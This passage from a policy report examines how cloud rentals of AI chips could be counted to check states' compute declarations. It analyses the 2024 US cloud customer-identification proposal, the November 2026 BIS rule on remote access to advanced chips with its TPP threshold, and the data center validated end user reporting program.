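4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, with supporting records.

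Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as "novel", since nobody yet uses it for export controls or other verification. They give it medium effectiveness, meaning it offers real assurance but a sophisticated customer could get around it. They call it "relatively invasive", a grade below physical inspections. These ratings are their own judgments rather than test results.

The provider does the counting in this process, so it is less independent than the word "audit" suggests. The check in the third step compares the provider's records with one another, so it would catch careless mistakes more easily than a deliberate lie. To do much better, the outside auditors would have to examine the underlying logs, and the US government has not yet set up a system for accrediting them.

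Checking state declarations would also require the dates of each rental. The half-yearly totals don't include these dates, so providers would have to report them from their allocation logs.

Providers would also need to share information, because each sees only its own part of a customer's activity. If they report only customers with more than 5,000 chips, a company that rents 4,000 from each of three providers would have 12,000 chips and appear in no report. Scher and Thiergart go further and recommend assuming that a provider's many customers might all be working for a single actor.

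Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform like the ones banks use to warn each other about fraud. Egan and Heim make a similar suggestion but point out that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Alternatively, every provider could report all of its sizable customers to one agency, which could then add up the rentals. The agency would need a common identifier for each parent company to match a customer's accounts. The threshold for reporting would also have to be low.

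### From managed cloud to colocation

How much a provider can see also depends on what it rents out. In a managed cloud, the provider runs the basic software on each server, and the customer runs programs on top of it. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole server and controls nearly all its software. A customer can also lease an entire cluster for months or years. In colocation, the customer brings its own chips, and the provider supplies only space, power and cooling.

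| Arrangement | What the provider knows about the number of chips | What it knows about their use |
|---|---|---|
| Managed cloud | Exact number, often by the hour | Can read utilization, power and network traffic |
| Bare-metal rental | Exact number | Mostly power and network traffic |
| Whole-cluster lease | Exact number, fixed in the contract | Varies with who runs the software |
| Colocation | No need to know | Mostly total power |

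Providers can measure utilization best in a managed cloud. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud customer trying to hide a training run cannot easily interfere with the provider's readings, because it doesn't control the host software or the hardware. An operator with its own hardware controls all of the software and could send false readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that today's chips provide few readings an outsider can trust when the operator controls the software. Bare-metal customers are in between. They may control the software that reads the chips' counters, but the provider still owns the building, the power supply and usually the network.

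For counting chips, however, a bare-metal rental is as good as a managed cloud, and a whole-cluster lease may be easiest. INF Tech's rental in Indonesia seems to have been close to such a lease. One contract would establish the cluster's capacity, even if the provider never learned whether the chips were in use, but it would not show whether the customer had sublet some of them.

Colocation is the exception, because the landlord's business does not depend on the number of chips. The landlord may know that a tenant uses 20 megawatts, but how many chips that represents depends on the chip model and on how much of the power goes to other equipment. Ansari adds that nobody can tell from power use alone whether a tenant is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. If a Chinese company installs its own chips in a Malaysian data center this way, the invoice and customs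 records for the chips would be better evidence than anything the landlord has.

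## What would the 2024 US proposal have made cloud providers report?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model with possible uses in hacking. Each report would have given the customer's identity, the type of chip and the estimated amount of computation. Nobody would have had to report how many chips a country's companies rented in total. As far as the public record shows, the proposal has been dormant since 2025.

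### Two executive orders

The proposal began as a measure against hackers, who can rent servers from an American provider, launch attacks from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. On January 19, 2021, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. In a letter to Congress, the White House (2021) described the order as a further step under the national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Commerce asked the public for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments.

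On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. It added a reporting requirement for foreign AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, proposed one rule to carry out both orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments until April 29.

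The rule would apply to any American person or company that offered IaaS, including resellers. Commerce defined IaaS broadly, to cover bare-metal servers, virtual servers and networks that keep copies of web pages close to their readers. But the rule would not cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries, which could be a large gap for AI chips abroad. If Oracle rented chips to ByteDance in Johor through a Malaysian subsidiary, for example, the subsidiary would not count as a US provider. It might count as a foreign reseller, but only if it got the chips through an account with an American provider such as its parent. Indosat, which rents its own chips to INF Tech in Indonesia, would have no duties under the rule.

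### The customer identification program

Each provider would need a written customer identification program, its own procedure for establishing who its customers are. Before opening an account for a foreign company, it would collect:

- the company's name, including any other names it uses in business
- its main place of business, the country under whose law it is organized, and the places from which it will use the service
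- the names of its beneficial owners
- how it pays, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses from which it manages the account, with the date and time of each access

Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers after the 2021 comments convinced it that checking them would be too burdensome. The provider would verify the rest, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If the customer and all its beneficial owners turned out to be American, the rule would not apply to the account.

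Commerce defined beneficial owners much as Egan and Heim had the year before, with the same 25% threshold. Under this definition a beneficial owner is always an individual, which makes the records harder to use for checking state declarations. A large listed company may have no individual shareholder with 25%, so the file on its subsidiary might list a senior manager and omit the parent company.

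Providers would keep these files for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The files would mainly be for law enforcement, who could ask for them during an investigation. Providers would not routinely send them to Commerce.

### Resellers and yearly certificates

An American provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same standard. If Commerce asked for a copy of the reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to deliver it. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce could thus influence companies outside its direct reach through their contracts with American providers. Yunda Technology, the intermediary through which Shenzhen University got access to Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud, would probably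 have had to identify the university.

Every year, each provider would also send Commerce a certificate for its own program and those of its foreign resellers. The certificate would explain how the provider verified identities and how it detected hacking and large AI training runs. It would give the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose owners the provider had failed to verify.

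One item on the form, a description of the provider's services and "customer bases in foreign jurisdictions", comes close to what a check on declarations needs. But Commerce did not specify a unit or level of detail, so a provider could have complied without mentioning chips.

Providers with a strong program against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the reports on AI training.

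### The report on AI training

A provider would have to report any transaction it had "knowledge" of that was by or for a foreign person and resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. Knowledge included being aware that such a transaction was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The American company would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the credits would go toward training a covered model.

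A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Providers would also have 15 days to answer follow-up questions or correct a mistake.

Besides the details in the customer file, each report would include:

- the estimated number of arithmetic operations in the training run
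- the expected start and end dates
- the main type of AI chip
- how the customer protects the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from theft
- any serious security breaches in the previous four years

Commerce left the definition of a covered model unfinished. It started from the "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's order. That term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A covered model would either meet the technical conditions in that definition or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it would also be able to help with activities such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. Many ordinary language models can help someone write a fraudulent email, so this wording alone would exclude few large models.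 Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warned that a broad definition could produce reports on nearly every foreign party that trained an AI model.

Commerce planned to publish precise technical conditions later, possibly including a compute threshold. BSA, a software industry group, suggested limiting the reports to training that uses very large amounts of compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. This would have spared providers a lot of paperwork but left sizable rentals unreported. The company from state B, for example, would need about 11 months to reach 10²⁶ operations with its 10,000 H100s at 35% utilization.

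### Special measures and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts through two "special measures". One would apply to customers in a foreign jurisdiction where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks or supplied them to attackers. The other would apply to individual foreign persons or companies with a pattern of doing so. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. The proposal's introduction says providers would have to comply 30 days after a measure is published, but the draft regulation gives them at least 180 days.

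A false declaration of AI compute would not have been grounds for a special measure, since both required evidence of malicious cyber activity.

Providers that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a contract the size of Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan, the penalty could reach $2.4 billion. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

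### Objections and replies

Agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule, but Commerce does not seem to have issued one. Its available replies are therefore in the proposal itself, where it responded to similar comments from 2021.

Cost was a major objection. The Department of Commerce estimated that checking one customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Its estimate of the total cost ranged from about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year, mostly because it did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud and web hosting companies, replied with a survey of banks in which one customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of its members estimated that a small company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Commerce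 had tried to limit the burden by letting providers design their own programs and letting American resellers adopt their supplier's program.

The coalition's figures are a strong argument against checking every customer who rents a small server. They matter much less for large AI rentals, because even a $4,500 check is a tiny expense next to a contract for thousands of chips.

Others objected on privacy grounds. The technology policy think tank ITIF warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that hackers would try to steal the identity documents providers collected. It also argued that a 1986 US privacy law bars providers from giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies, and that none seemed to fit. ITIF expected the European Union to act against the rule because European governments already distrust American access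 to data held by US cloud companies. Commerce answered that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions in privacy law, but it did not name the exemptions. A report with only company names and chip counts would contain less personal data, though customers might still consider that information a trade secret.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that providers cannot see what customers run on their servers and lack the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous. It wanted providers to be able to rely on what customers told them. Commerce's "knowledge" requirement partly addresses the objection, because a provider with no reason to suspect a covered training run would have nothing to report. But even a provider that detects a training run can't tell from its readings what the model will be able to do. The objection is therefore strong against the rule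 as Commerce wrote it, though it would be weak against a rule that required providers to report the number of chips, which they need for billing.

Both groups predicted that foreign customers would leave for clouds outside the United States. The coalition added that some of those clouds might be more open to influence by foreign governments. In 2021, Commerce had answered similar comments by saying that it had tried to keep costs to American business low. If the prediction were right, the rule would drive away some of the rentals it was meant to record. Small customers could switch easily, but anyone who wanted thousands of AI chips would have had fewer alternatives, since by King's count American providers have most of the supply. Still, the Tencent and INF Tech deals show that large customers can find other suppliers.

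Commenters also doubted that the checks would catch hackers. A presidential advisory committee had concluded in 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse, and ITIF pointed out that criminals could use stolen payment details, shell companies or accounts bought from verified customers. Commerce offered little evidence to the contrary. But a company can't rent 10,000 chips for months with a stolen credit card, so of these methods, shell companies are the main worry for checking declarations.

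### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the White House (2025) noted when it extended the cyber emergency that year. Biden's order had been the basis for the AI training reports and the duties on foreign resellers.

Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, seems to still be in force. The March 24, 2026 notice that extended the emergency for another year still lists it and marks only Biden's order as revoked (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce could probably still finalize the identity checks and special measures under Trump's order, but it would need a new order or some other legal authority to require the AI reports.

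AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule or notice of withdrawal is known since then, so as of December 2026 the proposal is best described as dormant, although Commerce may still formally regard it as pending. A proposed rule is not binding, so no provider has had to file a report under it. The US rule of November 2026 on large rentals to Chinese companies is a separate measure.

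### How useful it would be for checking a declaration

If the rule had taken effect, Commerce would have learned the following about a foreign customer training a covered model:

| What a checker needs | What the AI training report would contain |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Name, address and country of incorporation |
| Ultimate parent company | Only the individuals who own or control the customer |
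| Type of chip | Main type used |
| Number of chips | Not required |
| Where the chips are | Not required |
| Period of use | Expected start and end of the training run |
| Amount of computation | Estimated number of operations |
| Total rented by each country's companies | Not required |

The locations required on the form are the customer's place of business and the place from which it requests the training. The report would be the same whether a company in Shenzhen used chips in Malaysia or Virginia, so a checker could not tell which host state to ask about the chips.

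A checker could try to work out the number of chips by rearranging the formula for operations:

number of chips = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds)

Suppose the company from state B trains for 90 days on about 10,000 H100s at 35% utilization, and its provider reports 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The report would not have to include utilization, and the formula gives about 7,000 chips at 50% utilization and 17,500 at 20%. If B had declared only 7,000 chips, Commerce could not show from the report that the figure was false, even though the provider would have known the exact number.

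Many rentals would produce no report. A provider would not have to report a company that rented chips only to run a finished model, because the company would not be training anything, and some training runs would fall outside the definition of a covered model. Adding up the reports would therefore give only a minimum for each country, perhaps a very low one. To support a check on declarations, Commerce would have had to ask providers to report every large rental, whatever its purpose, with the number of chips, their location and the customer's ultimate parent.

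The proposal also had no procedure for sharing the reports with other governments. The reports would have covered only foreign customers, so even if Commerce had shared them, neither China nor any other state could have used them to check an American declaration.

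## What does US law now require when foreign data centers rent chips to Chinese companies?

Since November 19, 2026, US law has required a license to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center that will rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. A data center that already has its chips also needs a license before it starts renting that much to Chinese companies. The US government will learn about some rentals from license applications, but the rule does not create a register of who rents what.

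### Renting was not exporting

For most of the cloud's history, the US government did not treat renting out a computer as exporting it. In a January 2009 advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how its rules apply), BIS concluded that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to US export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

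Export controls apply to items, such as chips, software and technical plans. A cloud customer sends data and gets results back, but the chip stays in the data center, so renting it does not export it to the customer. BIS likewise did not count foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

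BIS required a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, even one in Indonesia. INF Tech would have needed a license to buy its 2,304 Blackwells there, but Indosat could buy them without one and rent them to INF Tech.

BIS narrowed this gap slightly on May 13, 2025, with a policy statement warning that exporters might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial rentals.

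### The license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and the details could still change. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in such documents.

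BIS issued the rule but did not draft it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

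The new restriction on rentals is § 744.24 of the US export regulations. It applies to three kinds of transaction: an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, which is a change in who uses an item, or for what, within one foreign country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the conditions. The company that makes the transaction needs a license if it has "knowledge" at the time that:

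- the chips will be used in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power
- this computing power is for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there

Country Group D:5 also includes Russia and Iran, but Chinese companies are the main target. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

"Knowledge" has as broad a meaning here as in the 2024 proposal, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A Malaysian provider that signs a contract with a new Singapore company therefore has to find out who owns that company.

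The ultimate-parent test is a clear improvement on the 2024 proposal, which would have required records of only the individuals behind a customer. A state declaration would need almost the same test to assign a rental to the right customer state.

Who needs the license depends on when the data center takes on its Chinese customers:

| When the rental begins | Who needs a license |
|---|---|
| The seller knows of the planned rental when it supplies the chips | The exporter, reexporter or transferor |
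| The data center takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips | The data center's owner or operator, or another party that makes the transfer |
| The rental began before the rule was published | The data center, within 90 days |

The second row gives the rule much of its reach. Suppose a provider in Japan buys 5,000 chips for Japanese customers and a year later rents them all to Tencent. The rule requires a license for that change in use, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale.

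A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Many US export controls exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value (the *de minimis* exception), but BIS has ruled out that exception here.

For existing rentals, the 90 days end on February 17, 2027. A data center that continues them after that without a license will "face future export restrictions". This therefore mainly threatens its supply of new chips, which matters a lot to a neocloud that wants to buy every new generation from Nvidia but little to an operator that plans to rent out its current chips until they wear out.

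BIS will review license applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It is unknown how many licenses BIS will grant. The number will affect how much the government learns, because data centers have little reason to apply if they expect BIS to refuse.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

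A data center can rent 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a license, and the 759th takes it over the limit.

The calculation for Nvidia's newer racks needs one more rule. A chip can have a different TPP for each length of number it handles, and US export regulations use the highest. For the Blackwell racks, that can be the figure for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia gives its GB200 rack, which holds 72 chips, a peak of about 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 2,880,000. The later GB300 rack also has 72 chips, with a 4-bit peak of about 1,080,000 trillion operations a second:

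| Equipment | TPP | Threshold ÷ TPP | Most that fit under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,824 | 758.3 | 758 chips |
| One GB200 rack | 2,880,000 | 4.2 | 4 racks |
| One GB300 rack | 4,320,000 | 2.8 | 2 racks |

A single rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, comes to 10 million TPP at its training speed, or 14.4 million at the higher inference speed that Nvidia announced in January 2026, so one rack could be enough to require a license. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will apply to smaller and smaller installations as chips improve.

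The GB300 also shows a weakness of TPP as a common unit for declarations. Its TPP is 50% higher than the GB200's because it is faster with 4-bit numbers, but the two are about equally fast with the 16-bit numbers common in training. States that declared their compute in H100-equivalents would have to agree on which speed to use, or they could honestly report different totals for the same racks.

The large rentals reported in the press are far above the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks are nearly eight times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan, at a TPP of about 36,000 each, are about 45 times. Shenzhen University's $28,000 account on Amazon's cloud would be far below it. A customer with exactly 758 H100s, at 35% utilization, would need more than 14 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The US threshold is therefore a fairly strict limit on training frontier models,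 but it could leave out many smaller rentals if used as a cutoff for counting a country's rented compute.

### Linked data centers and split rentals

A company could try to stay under the limit by splitting its rentals across many data centers. To prevent this, BIS counts the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

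A company that wants 10,000 H100s would need to spread them across at least 14 unlinked data centers to stay under the threshold at each one. It could use them to answer users' questions, since each question needs only a few chips. Training one large model on them would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites well enough might turn them into linked data centers. The rule is therefore more likely to cover large training clusters than the same number of chips spread out to serve users, but a declaration of rented capacity would have to include both.

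Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could have an innocent reason for separating it, such as keeping compliance simple, or could do it to bring each site below the limit.

Law firms word the threshold slightly differently. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, and Wiley refers to compute for "an entity". The difference matters when several unrelated customers share a data center. If three Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s in one Johor data center, each is below the limit, but together they use 2,100 H100s, nearly three times the limit. If their use were added together, BIS would know more about Chinese use, and a company could not avoid the limit by dividing its rental among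 subsidiaries with hidden owners.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations, and Alibaba, which runs online shops, are obvious candidates for the exemption.

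The exemption is the hardest part of the rule to enforce because it depends on what the customer computes, which providers normally don't see. All the other conditions depend on facts that a provider knows or can investigate, such as the number of chips and the customer's parent company. Monitoring methods that can distinguish training from other work would not show whether the exemption applies, because companies train recommender systems too. A customer could also run recommendations on its chips at first and later use them to train a language model.

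The exemption leaves a gap of unknown size for anyone checking a declaration. A company could use thousands of chips for recommendations without the data center applying for a license, and it could then put the same chips to another use.

### Five countries and a monthly report

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who rents the chips. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

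Chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if someone files reports on the chips. Oracle can therefore supply its data centers in Johor without a license for each shipment. Indosat, however, needs a license for any new chips it brings into Indonesia, even if all its customers are Indonesian.

Accounts differ on who files the reports. Stan says the American companies file them monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file. The law firm's account is probably more exact, since it follows the categories of the regulations. Both accounts may often describe the same company, because an American cloud company that ships servers to its own foreign data center is both the exporter and the recipient. If the cloud company buys the servers from a supplier that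 ships them directly, the supplier would file.

It is less clear what the reports must contain. In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions only "certain reporting requirements". Since the exemption is for chips going to a particular company in a particular country, a useful report would have to identify the chips, the recipient and the destination. Nothing in the summary indicates that reports must also cover the recipient's own cloud customers. The reports are therefore more likely to help count chips by location, for example to check Malaysia's declaration as a host state, than to help count the chips Chinese companies use.

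American companies are still subject to § 744.24 despite the exemption. If Oracle rents ByteDance chips totaling more than 12 million TPP in Johor, Oracle can bring in the chips without the five-country license, but the rental would require a separate license unless ByteDance used the chips only for recommendations.

### Why the rule controls chips instead of rentals

BIS attached the restriction to the chips, whose export, reexport and transfer it already had the power to control, rather than writing a simpler rule against unlicensed large rentals to Chinese companies. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the position of the 2009 and 2014 opinions but does not entirely overturn it. Providing computing power is still not an export in itself, but supplying a chip for large rentals to Chinese companies, or switching a chip to that use, requires a license.

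This approach also applies to foreign companies. BIS can set conditions for Indosat because Indosat wants American chips. The US also claims control over chips made abroad with American technology, so it can regulate an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and bought by a Malaysian company.

The approach also leaves gaps. A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so a data center in Virginia could apparently still rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a license under this rule. The rule also doesn't cover chips made without American technology, such as any that Chinese manufacturers may be able to build independently and install abroad. Finally, the rule regulates transactions in chips, and a rental that continues unchanged involves no new transaction. BIS seems to have addressed this last gap with the 90-day deadline and the threat to future supplies.

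The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main legal basis for BIS's controls, to let the Commerce Department control remote access to items as it controls their export. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would become law only if the Senate also passed it and the president signed it.

With that power, BIS could regulate the rental of any chip, even one in Virginia, regardless of when it had arrived. BIS would also have a stronger legal position if a company cited the old opinions to challenge the November rule in court. But the act itself would not require providers to report anything. BIS would still have to write a rule requiring them to report who rented how many chips, and for how long.

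### Disputes over earlier rentals

The rule also includes several statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements significant but "contestable". Companies have a good argument that those rentals were legal, since BIS had twice told the industry that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. Wiley also thinks US export controls did not bar such rentals before November.

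The dispute could affect how much the government learns. To continue an existing rental, a data center operator has to disclose it to BIS in a license application. If the operator fears that BIS will treat the earlier part of the rental as a violation, it may prefer to end the contract quietly. BIS would get more applications, and a better record of past rentals, if it promised not to penalize operators who disclosed them.

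The Chinese government objects to the whole rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

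### What chip sellers now ask

Nvidia had begun to limit its partners' Chinese business before the rule appeared. The Financial Times reported on November 3 that Nvidia had set a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and for new contracts, and it was uncertain whether partners had to comply, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026).

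A percentage is also a poor substitute for a threshold. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit. A provider with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 of them to Chinese companies would break the limit, even though it would not need a license.

Two people told CNBC that the sellers who refuse to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese renters set that condition after the rule took effect. A total refusal is easier for a seller to manage than a threshold, because the seller does not have to work out whether a customer's data centers are linked or how to total its chips. Stan also reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian data centers are looking for American customers instead, and the price of renting a B300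 has fallen by about 7% in a month. These are early signs that the rule is reducing Chinese demand for rented chips, although prices can fall for other reasons, and the chips for sale may still go to other buyers with Chinese customers.

Before it allocates chips to a neocloud, Nvidia now requires not just a percentage but a list of the neocloud's customers and the capacity each one needs, according to a report in The Information that Faisal summarizes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment on it. If the report is accurate, these lists would come close to what is needed to check declarations, since they would link named customers of every nationality to amounts of computing power across many providers. But they record what neoclouds expect to rent out, not what they actually rent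 out, and a neocloud competing for scarce chips has a reason to exaggerate demand and leave out Chinese customers.

### Which facts reach the US government

A standard BIS license application names the buyer and the end user, the type, quantity and value of the items, and their intended use. A data center that applies in order to serve a Chinese company would therefore have to reveal much of what a checker wants to know about that rental. The picture is much thinner for everyone else:

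| Fact | Who has it under the November rule |
|---|---|
| New chips for non-American companies in the five countries | BIS, through license applications |
| New chips for American companies in the five countries | BIS, through the monthly reports |
| A Chinese customer's rental above the threshold | BIS, if someone applies for a license |
| A Chinese customer's rental below the threshold | The data center |
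| Chips that a Chinese customer uses only for recommendations | The data center |
| Rentals to customers from outside Country Group D:5 and Macau | The data center |
| Actual start and end dates, hours and utilization | The data center, unless BIS asks for them |

US export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years and produce them if BIS asks. BIS could therefore obtain some of the facts in the lower rows during an investigation, at least from companies that want to keep buying American chips. But it would first need a reason to ask, and it would get one data center's records at a time.

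Suppose China declared that its companies rent 700,000 H100-equivalents abroad. BIS could check this by adding up the rentals in its license files. If they totaled 900,000 on the same date, the declaration would very likely be too low. BIS would learn very little from a total of 200,000, because the other 500,000 could consist of small rentals, chips running exempt recommender systems, chips in the United States and rentals made without a required license, or China could have declared too much.

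This problem would get worse if the rule succeeded in restricting rentals. A data center that drops its Chinese customers, or moves them below the threshold, has no license application to file. Careful operators would then disappear from BIS's records, and the largest remaining rentals to Chinese companies might be those of operators who had decided not to tell BIS.

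## What must approved data centers abroad report to the United States?

The United States already collects information about data centers abroad as a condition of selling them AI chips. Its most detailed program requires approved data centers to name their customers, report their chips twice a year and let US officials inspect their records. But no data center is publicly known to have joined, and the reporting terms of the large chip approvals in the Gulf are mostly secret.

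### The Data Center Validated End User program

Sellers normally need a license to ship advanced chips to certain countries. A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so sellers can ship to it without applying for a license each time. BIS had long run this program for companies in China and India, mostly chip factories and their suppliers. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it that October to data centers in any country where advanced chips require a license, except those in Country Group D:5. The program is voluntary, and a data center that BIS turns down can still buy chips under ordinary licenses. BIS expected only about ten applications.

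The application asks for much more than a chip order would. Among other things, the data center has to give BIS:

- its owners, subsidiaries and addresses, and its ties to any government or military
- the chips it wants, and why it needs them
- its current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevent this
- how much compute each intended use requires
- how it controls customers' access and monitors activity on its network
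- how it keeps Chinese equipment out of its supply chain

A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments then decides. Approval must be unanimous, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, an online copy of the committee's procedures. The committee also considers whether the host state has promised that the chips will be used safely and securely. The data center can't make this promise itself, so its government has to contact the Commerce and State departments.

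Customer screening depends on the customer list, the data center's own access controls and the conditions in its approval letter. BIS's examples of these conditions include a ban on access for anyone working for a company on its Entity List (a US trade blacklist) and a limit on the computing power that customers from countries of concern may use. The program has no standard identity check like the one in the 2024 proposal for cloud providers.

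### Two reports a year

An approved data center has to report to BIS by July 15 for the first half of the year and by January 15 for the second half. The report covers:

- the current inventory of chips received under the program
- when they arrived and who received them
- how the data center's compute is being used
- the current customers, with a description of what each one uses

Companies that reexport chips to the data center also report twice a year, giving the quantity, value and destination. BIS could compare the two sets of reports, as in mirror reporting, except that both go to the same government. If reexporters had delivered 20,000 chips and the data center listed 16,000, BIS would ask about the other 4,000. There would be few innocent explanations, because an approved data center may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

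US officials can also inspect the records behind the reports, including on site. This makes the program stronger than the compute provisioning audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, because an inspector can compare the inventory with the servers in the building.

The reports are much weaker as rental records. The rule does not explicitly require the description of a customer's use to include a number of chips, or the list to name the customer's ultimate parent. The list is also of "current" customers. Suppose the company from state B rents 10,000 H100s in an approved data center from January 10 to April 10. The July report covers that period, but the data center's operator could argue that a customer who left in April is no longer current. BIS could close these gaps through the approval letter, since it sets conditions for each data center separately.

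When the program began, the list of validated end users contained only companies that BIS had approved under the older program, and no data centers. No data center is publicly known to have been approved since, so there is no evidence of how accurate the reports would be or how often US officials would visit.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have added

Three months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put countries into three tiers. Close allies could import chips freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China remained barred, and more than 120 other countries faced national caps on imports. The standard cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

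The rule also split the data center program into universal VEUs, which could build data centers in many countries under one approval, and national VEUs, which needed an approval for each country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ on the rule, a national VEU would have its own TPP allocation in the host country, separate from the country's cap.

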